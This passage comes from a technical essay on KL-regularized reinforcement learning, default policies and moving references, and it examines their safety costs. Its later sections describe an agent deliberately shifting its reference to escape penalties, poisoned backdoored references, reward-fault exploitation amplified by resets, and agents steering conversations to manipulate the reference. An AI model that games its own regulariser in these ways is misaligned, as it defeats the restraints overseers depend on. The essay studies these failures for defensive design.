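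People show a weak form of the predicted bias. *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression* found that people whose choices depended less on the situation were more inclined to pick a wrong action they often took in other situations over an equally wrong one they rarely took. The correlation was small (−0.18).

### Learning a default without copying the agent

In reinforcement learning, the default policy can be trained alongside the agent. The agent learns to maximize reward minus the control cost, while the default learns to predict the agent's actions. If both receive the same information, the default can copy the agent exactly, in which case the cost vanishes and the default no longer steers the agent towards anything.

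*Information Asymmetry in KL-Regularized RL* (Galashov et al., 2019) prevents this by hiding part of the agent's information from the default. The default then has to learn the agent's average behaviour across situations it cannot tell apart. By the derivation above, the lowest possible average penalty is the mutual information between the hidden part and the action, given what the default receives, so the agent is penalised for reacting to what its default cannot observe.

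The experiments used simulated bodies, including a four-legged walker and a humanoid, that had to reach targets, collect apples in a maze or push boxes. Some defaults received only the state of the body, such as its joint angles. Others also received some or all of the information about the task. When the body was complex and the agent earned a reward only on reaching a goal, a default with limited information made learning much faster, and the body-only default usually helped most. It had learned how to walk, which is useful whatever the target. The penalty for departing from this default was low while the four-legged walker moved between targets and rose sharply near each one, where the walker had to stop and turn.

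The benefit largely disappeared with simple bodies or with rewards that guided the agent at every step. Galashov and colleagues suggest that a simple body has little structure for a default policy to capture, and that frequent rewards already make learning easy.

A second set of tests used DMLab, a collection of 30 three-dimensional game worlds, with 648 possible actions. An agent with a uniform default did poorly. A learned default did better even when it received no information and could only record how often the agent took each action. It learned to move forward about 70% of the time and backward about 10%, which explores a maze better than moving at random. Learned defaults brought no gain when the agent had a shorter list of actions that people had already chosen to favour moving forward.

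*Behavior Priors for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Tirumala, Galashov and colleagues, 2020) looked more closely at what each default learns. In one task, a four-legged agent had to push a box to one target and then walk to another. Each part earned a reward of 10, and completing both earned a bonus of 50. Most agents learned to walk to the target and never discovered the reward for the box. A default that received only the state of the body learned to wander, one that also received the box's position learned to push the box around, and one that received the targets' positions instead of the box's learned to walk to the targets. The default with the box's position led to the fastest learning. In three further tasks, every default helped, and those with partial information did better than those with full information.

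The best default policy depends on the next task. Tirumala and colleagues point out that if that task penalized touching the box, the default that walks to targets might be better than the one that pushes boxes.

They also warn that an average of good behaviours can be a bad behaviour. Suppose an agent must turn left when a light is on and right when it is off, but its default policy doesn't receive the light's state as input. The ideal default would turn each way half the time. But many programs represent a default over steering angles as a single bell curve, and the best-fitting curve would peak at straight ahead, which is never correct.

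*Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* limits the default policy's complexity instead of its information. This limit controls how complicated a habit can become and how fast it forms.

### A default policy in the brain

Piray and Daw's model of the brain uses a default for a different purpose, which is to make planning easier. For problems that end when the agent reaches one of several goals, they write Todorov's linear equation as

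exp(v/β) = M P exp(r/β).

Here v lists the values of the states on the way to the goals, and r lists the rewards at the goals. P gives the probability, under the default policy, of stepping directly from each state to each goal. M, the *default representation*, measures how close the states are to one another under that policy, counting the costs along the way. The brain can store M and reuse it when rewards change.

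Piray and Daw show that reusing M accounts for several examples of replanning. In a version of a classic experiment, rats explored a maze with two end boxes and then received shocks in one of them. On their next run they avoided the path to that box, although they had not walked it since the shocks. A rival model, the successor representation, also stores where the animal tends to go, but it assumes that the animal will keep making its old choices at later junctions, so it can fail when a new reward should change those choices. People often succeed in these cases, as does the linear model. *Reward-Aware Proto-Representations in Reinforcement Learning* found a similar advantage in artificial agents that had to avoid low-reward regions.

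A new wall is harder to handle because it alters M. Piray and Daw calculate the new M by adding a correction for the wall. They suggest that border cells, neurons that fire near walls, represent such corrections, and that grid cells, which fire in a regular pattern across space, encode M itself. As evidence, they cite an experiment in which the grid pattern changed when walls formed a zigzag corridor, but not when rats were taught to run the same zigzag in an open space. A map tied to the animal's current behaviour should have changed in both cases.

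The same default can also bias the agent toward habits if it gradually comes to resemble what the agent usually does. In a simulation with four rooms, Piray and Daw let the default learn from 1,000 runs to one goal, then moved the goal. The agent did better than one with a uniform default when the new goal was in the same room, but worse when it was in another room, because the agent tended to enter the old room first.

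The control cost also explains why some tasks feel effortful. In the Stroop task, people must name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour, and they often read the word instead. Reading is more practised, so it is more likely under the default policy. If the default policy reads the word 90% of the time, the reward for a correct answer is 1 and β is 0.5, the agent names the ink correctly 45% of the time. Doubling the reward raises this to 86%. In experiments, too, people make fewer errors when they can earn money.

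A third bias is responding to irrelevant cues. Rats learn that a light predicts a certain food and, separately, that pressing a lever produces it. When the light comes on, they press that lever more, even when they are full and even though the light has no effect on what the lever does. The model predicts this because an agent with nothing to gain follows its default policy, which the light has shifted towards that food.

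As Piray and Daw acknowledge, these biases follow from the control cost alone, so a simpler learner with the same cost and no ability to plan would also show them. The evidence for planning comes from the replanning experiments. The model also assumes that the agent can choose its next state, so it overvalues gambles. If every action in a state leads to +10 or −10 with equal probability, the model values that state as if the agent could choose the +10.

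Lancia, Eluchans and colleagues (2023), in *Humans account for cognitive costs when finding shortcuts*, applied the idea to people who had followed a set route through a virtual maze five times. They treated that route as the default and calculated the control cost of each path that people later took between landmarks. Under this default, walking the familiar route backwards has a high control cost. People told to take shortcuts found shorter paths than people who could go any way they liked, but their paths had higher control costs and were less often the shortest possible for that cost. People who could choose freely departed from the route more when a shortcut saved more. The costs are calculated from the paths themselves, so the study doesn't independently show how much effort anyone made.

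People also seem to adjust how much they trust their habits. Kahn and Daw (2025), in *Humans rationally balance detailed and temporally abstract world models*, had 100 people hunt for treasure by choosing one of two islands and then one of two boats there. The odds changed from time to time, and a person's earlier boat choices then pointed sometimes to the better island and sometimes to the worse one. People relied less on predictions from their past choices after changes that made those predictions misleading.

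### Harmful habits are free

Deliberation costs measure effort, which has no fixed relation to harm. Suppose a software agent has emptied temporary folders thousands of times by running a delete command without looking inside. Its default policy runs the command 99% of the time and looks first 1% of the time. It then reaches a folder containing the only copy of a customer's records. The charge is 0.01 nats for running the command and 4.61 for looking first. If looking first is worth 3 more than running the command, the agent looks 80% of the time when β is 0.5, 17% when β is 1 and 3% when β is 3. Raising β to make the agent more cautious would therefore make it more likely to delete the records.

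Hiding information from a learned default can create a similar problem. If a warehouse robot's default receives only the state of its body, the robot is charged for reacting to anything else, including a person who steps into its path. Stopping for that person incurs a high charge for the same reason that turning at a target did for the four-legged walker. Giving the default the person's position would remove the charge only if the robot already usually stops for people.

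An effort penalty discourages harm that requires an unusual plan, such as a fraud the agent has never tried. If the default policy follows the agent's behaviour, this protection weakens each time the agent repeats the fraud, because repetition lowers the penalty.

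## References that move or that the agent can influence

A reference moves if it is a default policy that follows the agent's own behaviour, or if designers deliberately replace it during training. It may also shift unintentionally when designers estimate it from records, people or surroundings that the agent has already affected. An agent that plans far enough ahead may do better by shifting its reference on purpose, because behaviour that once incurred a large charge for departing from the reference then incurs a small one.

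### The reset ratchet

In a reference reset, designers replace the reference with the agent's most recent policy and carry on training. Suppose they train the agent to its exact optimum in each round and reset the reference before the next. The first round tilts the original reference π₀ by exp(r/β), where r is the reward. The second round tilts the result by the same factor again, which gives π₀ exp(2r/β) after renormalising. After n rounds,

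πₙ ∝ π₀ exp(nr/β).

Running n rounds with a penalty weight of β gives the same policy as a single round with a weight of β/n. For example, ten rounds at β = 10 give the same policy as one round at β = 1. Each round raises the odds of high-reward behaviour, and no later round lowers them.

The table follows the complaint agent, which starts with the clerk as its reference. The rewards are again 0 for silence, 1 for a reply and 2 for a refund, and β is 1.

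| Rounds | Probability of a refund | Cost in this round (nats) | Costs so far | KL divergence from the clerk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0.54 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.47 | 2.37 |
| 10 | 0.9992 | 0.0006 | 0.51 | 2.99 |

The agent incurs a penalty in each of the ten rounds, but the penalties total only 0.51 nats, while the final policy is 2.99 nats from the clerk. The penalties stay small because the agent can always keep its current policy with no penalty, so it changes only if the gain in reward is at least β times the penalty. Over all rounds, β times the total penalty therefore can't exceed the total gain in reward. But β no longer limits how far the agent ends up from the clerk. With enough rounds, the probability of a refund approaches 1 at any β.

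Repeated resets also magnify small errors in the reward. Suppose a reply is worth 1 and a faulty reward function assigns 1.1 to a refund. With a fixed clerk reference and β at 1, the agent issues refunds 6% of the time. After 100 rounds with resets, it issues them 99.9% of the time. Exact resets still keep an action at zero probability if it started there in the original reference, and they preserve the relative odds of actions with equal rewards.

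### Why developers reset anyway

*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists DeepSeek's training procedures, ProRL and the Kimi models among the methods that reset the reference. ProRL's developers adopted resets because the penalty for leaving a fixed reference came to dominate training and slowed it down. Huang and colleagues add, on theoretical grounds, that a fixed reference can make training extremely slow even when the base model is good.

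They treat each complete answer as one choice and measure a model by its *response coverage*, the average number of samples needed to get a best answer, where lower is better. Their theorem uses REINFORCE, a training method that repeatedly adjusts the model in the direction that most increases average reward minus any KL penalty.

The theorem concerns a single prompt, rewards of at most 1 and a base model with coverage of at most 6. For any ε up to 1/64, Huang and colleagues construct a problem in which training can't settle within ε of the best average reward until coverage has grown to roughly exp(1/√ε), up to a constant in the exponent. The number of training steps is at least proportional to this figure. They call this failure *coverage collapse*. It occurs with any weight on the KL penalty, including zero, and even if the program computes every adjustment exactly. Sampling a handful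 of answers from the base model and keeping the best would solve the same problem.

Average reward rises throughout, so a developer watching it would see no sign of the collapse at first. For example, suppose a model gives the best answer, worth 1, a sixth of the time, and a slightly worse answer, worth 0.9, half the time. The remaining third is spread over 1,000 wrong answers worth 0. REINFORCE raises an answer's score in proportion to the answer's probability times its advantage over the average reward, which is 0.617. The best answer has the larger advantage, but the slightly worse one is three times as common, so its score rises more than twice as fast. With a learning rate of 0.2, one step raises the average reward to 0.621 and lowers the best answer's probability from 16.67% to 16.61%. In Huang and colleagues' construction, this continues until the model hardly ever produces the best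 answer, and training stalls because it can rarely reinforce that answer.

A KL penalty towards the base model doesn't prevent this. The penalty has to be weak for the model to get within ε of the best reward, and a weak penalty doesn't noticeably pull the model back until the best answer has become extremely rare. The tilted reference would have kept that answer at least as likely as before, so the problem comes from the path training takes towards the tilted reference.

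With resets, designers can use a strong penalty and still make progress. Each round requires only a small change, which is easier to learn, and the changes accumulate. Huang and colleagues prove that after T rounds the shortfall in average reward is at most β ln(2C)/T, where C is the base model's coverage. Throughout training, the model also remains at least half as likely as the base model to give a best answer on most prompts.

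The guarantee requires each round to end very close to its exact optimum. With C at 6 and β at 1, getting within 0.01 of the best reward takes 249 rounds by this bound. The error in each round can then be at most about six billionths of a nat, and the guarantee about best answers holds for at least 80% of prompts. Huang and colleagues note that developers, by contrast, commonly take only one to four training steps per round. Their complete results, which also bound the number of training steps, apply to a simplified model with frozen internal features, and they leave tasks with many steps to later work.

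In practice, resets alone don't reliably prevent a model from losing abilities during training. Both ProRL models in Wu and colleagues' comparison lost more questions than they gained, although ProRL resets its reference. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because ProRL need not meet the theorem's conditions.

The theorem also assumes that the reward is the true goal. If the reward is faulty, the "best" answers the theorem protects exploit the fault, and the theorem guarantees that training will find them.

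### Resets compared with a falling penalty weight

If n rounds have the same optimum as one round at β/n, designers could keep the original reference and lower β instead. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested this on a one-billion-parameter model that summarised Reddit posts. They trained it with one reward model and scored the results with a stronger one, which stood in for people's true preferences. In the comparison run, they divided β by the round number, so both methods had the same optimum in every round.

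The falling weight did better than a constant one, but resets did better than both. Ackermann and colleagues suggest that resets keep the model near the region where the last round ended, and that the reward model is fairly accurate there. Within each round, the reward rose quickly and then levelled off. As training continued after that, the reward model's errors on the model's current answers fell, so the next round began with a more reliable reward.

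The advantage of resets over an ordinary KL penalty was less consistent across tasks. The table shows how often a judge preferred the trained model's answer to a reference answer.

| Task and model | Fixed reference | With resets |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |
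| General instructions, Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 16.9% | 17.4% |
| General instructions, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 27.6% | 27.1% |
| General instructions, Qwen 2.5 3B | 52.8% | 49.2% |

On general instructions, the best method at every model size used no reference. It directly discouraged training from settling where small changes to the model would sharply change the reward. With the 3B model, it won 59.2% of comparisons.

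In *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) studied moving references in methods that learn from a fixed set of preferred and rejected answers. They either copied the current model into the reference at regular intervals or blended the two at every step, giving the current model a weight of 60% or 80% in the main experiments. For a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, copying every 32 steps raised the win rate on a standard benchmark from 18.2% to 27.7%. At the same KL divergence from the initial model, models with moving references also scored higher with GPT-4 as judge on qualities such as helpfulness and harmlessness.

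Updating the reference too often made results worse. On a dialogue task with a smaller model, copying the policy into the reference every 64 steps lost to the fixed reference in 51% of comparisons and won in 30%, while copying every 512 steps won slightly more often than it lost. With Llama 3, intervals below 16 steps made training unstable.

These experiments mostly measure answer quality, which is weak evidence of whether a moving reference still restrains an agent in rare, dangerous situations. In the one direct test of resistance to misuse, Gorbatovski and colleagues ran two automated attacks that try to make a model answer forbidden questions. Updating the reference showed no benefit, as both attacks succeeded at least 94% of the time on every model, with or without updates.

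### References that track what the agent affects

A reference can also move because designers estimate it from data that the agent has influenced. Suppose the shop rebuilds its clerk reference every year from the previous year's complaint records, and the agent wrote some of those records. The clerks themselves never change. If the agent handles a share λ of the complaints, the new reference is

(1 − λ) × clerk + λ × agent.

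The agent then tilts this reference, and its new behaviour enters the next year's records. This repeats until the reference stops changing. The table shows where the reference settles when β = 1.

| Share of records from the agent | Refunds in the reference | Refunds by the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 13% |
| 10% | 6% | 16% |
| 50% | 30% | 55% |
| 90% | 85% | 94% |

When the agent's own actions make up a small share of the data the reference learns from, they do little harm, because the clerks' records keep pulling the reference back. A default policy that learns only from the agent's own actions has no such correction, so the process becomes the reset ratchet. This is why designers hide information from the default policy.

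Text on the web could have the same effect on a base model. If earlier models wrote part of the training text, a new base model picks up some of their habits, and a later agent that uses it as a reference is not penalised for repeating them. Like the shop example, this argument rests on the arithmetic above, which doesn't establish how large the effect is in practice. That depends on how much machine-written text developers can recognise and remove.

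People can also adapt to an agent, though the experimental evidence for this comes only from simulation. In Carroll and colleagues' 2022 experiments, simulated users gradually adopted tastes they expected the recommender to satisfy, while giving some weight to their existing tastes. Even the short-sighted recommender shifted their preferences, so a reference measured afterwards would have included the recommender's influence.

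Carroll and colleagues tried to avoid this by estimating natural preference shifts from logs of earlier recommenders, but their estimates made the manipulative recommender look better than it was. The items that people chose under the unpenalised long-term recommender had a total value of −1.09 when judged by users' true natural preferences, but 2.05 when judged by the model learned from logs. Across all three kinds of preferences, the true gap between the penalised and unpenalised recommenders was 9.7, and the estimated gap was 6.0. The estimates still ranked the two recommenders correctly, so they would have been good enough to choose between them.

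Baselines that describe the state of the world can move when someone restarts the agent. Suppose a water-tank controller incurs a penalty for each metre by which the level differs from where it was at the start. It lowers the level by two metres to save on pumping, and a software update then restarts it. The lowered level is now the starting state, so the controller no longer incurs a penalty for the change but would incur one for refilling the tank. Stepwise inaction renews its baseline at every step, so the same thing happens continually, without a restart.

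### When shifting the reference pays

In these examples the reference moves whether or not the agent benefits. An agent that plans beyond the next update has a reason to move it on purpose. With β at 1, the most that the complaint agent can earn per complaint, after subtracting the control cost, is

V(p) = ln Σ p(a) exp(r(a)),

where p is the reference. Under the clerk reference this is 1.02. Suppose the shop will rebuild the reference once, after a year, giving equal weight to the clerks' records and the agent's, and will then leave it alone.

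If the agent ignores the coming update and behaves as usual, each complaint is worth 1.02 in the first year and 1.11 afterwards. If it refunds everyone in the first year, each complaint that year is worth 2 − 3.00, or −1.00. But the rebuilt reference then gives refunds a probability of 52.5%, and each later complaint is worth 1.63. The agent gives up 2.02 per complaint in the first year and gains 0.52 per complaint in every later year, so four later years more than make up for the loss.

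Refunding everyone is a crude way to do this, and smaller shifts make up for their losses sooner. Near the agent's best policy, the loss from a small shift grows with the square of the shift's size, while the later gain grows in proportion to the size. An agent that gives any weight to the years after the update therefore does better by exaggerating its behaviour at least slightly. This can happen even if the agent has no explicit representation of the reference, as long as training rewards it for the later gain.

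Making the agent short-sighted removes its incentive to move the reference but doesn't stop the reference from moving, as Carroll and colleagues' short-sighted recommender shows. Their long-term recommender moved preferences further, which supports the claim that planning makes the problem worse. But that recommender had no reference, so the result doesn't directly show an agent manipulating its reference.

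A language model's predictions depend on the conversation so far, so an agent can change what a reference predicts by changing the conversation, even if the reference's weights are frozen. In a closer demonstration, Cohen and colleagues' silent teachers did this with a few empty turns. Those turns incurred large penalties, but they led the reference to predict more silence, so further silence incurred little penalty.

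### Poisoned references

Someone other than the agent can also corrupt a reference. An attacker who controls part of the training data can plant a *backdoor*, a harmful response that the model gives only when its input contains a particular trigger. If developers then use the poisoned model as the reference, the harmful response has almost no control cost when the trigger appears, while refusing has a high one. Resetting the reference during further training on ordinary tasks doesn't by itself remove the backdoor. If the reward is never computed on inputs with the trigger, tilting leaves the odds between the harmful response and a refusal unchanged, however many rounds there are.

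The evidence mostly concerns the opposite case, where the training data are bad and the reference is clean. *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) fine-tuned models on harmful examples while penalising departures from a frozen, safe copy. The method estimates the likelihood of a harmful answer from the model's internal activity and adjusts the penalty's strength accordingly. On a benchmark of harmful requests, a model complied about 97% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning and 1–9% of the time with the penalty. The penalty also reduced harm when the training data contained a backdoor.

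A KL penalty pulls a model towards its reference, so if the reference is a poisoned model, the penalty should help preserve the effects of the poisoning. *Kerkoporta* (2026), a study of attacks on coding agents, turned off the KL penalty when restoring a poisoned model's skills. It reasoned that a penalty towards the degraded copy would hold back the recovery, but did not measure this effect.

### Defences and their costs

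Freezing the reference stops the reset ratchet and keeps the agent's records out of later estimates, but the reference goes out of date. If the law changes and clerks start issuing refunds 40% of the time, the charge for a refund should be 0.92 nats, but under the frozen reference it stays at 3.00. Freezing also brings back the risk of coverage collapse and preserves any poison present at the start. It also doesn't stop an agent from steering a conversation to where the frozen model's predictions suit the agent, or from waiting for an event missing from the model's training data.

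Designers can keep the reference current by estimating it from people who have no contact with the agent. The shop could reserve some complaints for clerks who never see the agent's replies. The customers who made those complaints would lose any benefit the agent brings, and the clerks may still hear about its decisions from colleagues. The sample also has to be large. Estimating a refund rate of 5% to within one percentage point takes about 1,800 complaints at 95% confidence. For an action that clerks take once in 10,000 complaints, the shop would need about 30,000 complaints for a 95% chance of seeing at least one example. If the sample contains no example, a reference built directly from the frequencies gives the action a probability of zero.

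Another defence is to keep the original reference alongside the moving one and charge for departures from both. Let β₁ be the weight on the moving reference and β₂ the weight on the fixed one. In each round, the best policy is then

πₙ ∝ πₙ₋₁^w π₀^(1−w) exp( r/(β₁ + β₂) ), with w = β₁/(β₁ + β₂).

Every such policy has the form π₀ exp(aₙr) after renormalising. Substituting this into both sides gives

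aₙ = w aₙ₋₁ + 1/(β₁ + β₂),

which settles at 1/β₂. The policy therefore ends exactly where the fixed reference alone would have put it. The moving reference affects only how large a step the agent takes in each round. With β₁ at 1 and β₂ at 0.25, the complaint agent's refund probability reaches 0.68 after ten rounds and settles at 0.76, whereas without the fixed reference it would approach 1.

This combination keeps the small steps that make resets useful and restores a limit on the total change. Designers must still choose β₂, and so decide how far the agent can move from its original behaviour. They also have to keep a third model in memory during training, and some developers lack room for even a second. Huang and colleagues' guarantee covers resets alone, so it doesn't establish that the combination avoids coverage collapse.

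Carroll and colleagues' recommender also penalized departures from two references, each user's initial preferences and the natural shifts. They describe this as hedging between definitions of value. A penalty based only on initial preferences would encourage a recommender to keep people's tastes from changing. One based only on natural shifts would depend entirely on the estimate of those shifts.

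Designers can also cap the agent's cumulative departure from the original reference. After each round, they measure the KL divergence between the current policy and the original reference, and they stop resetting the reference when this divergence reaches the cap. In the complaint example, a cap of 0.9 nats would stop the ratchet after the third round, with refunds at 54%. The same cap on the sum of the per-round KL divergences would never take effect, because that sum is only 0.51 nats after ten rounds and hardly grows afterwards.

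A cap is simple to enforce while the original reference is still available, but its size is hard to choose. Gorbatovski and colleagues' models with moving references scored best on quality when they were further from the initial model than those with fixed references, so a tight cap would lose some of that improvement. A looser cap may also permit harmful changes. Cohen and colleagues allowed 10 nats, which was enough for an agent to learn to stop teaching.
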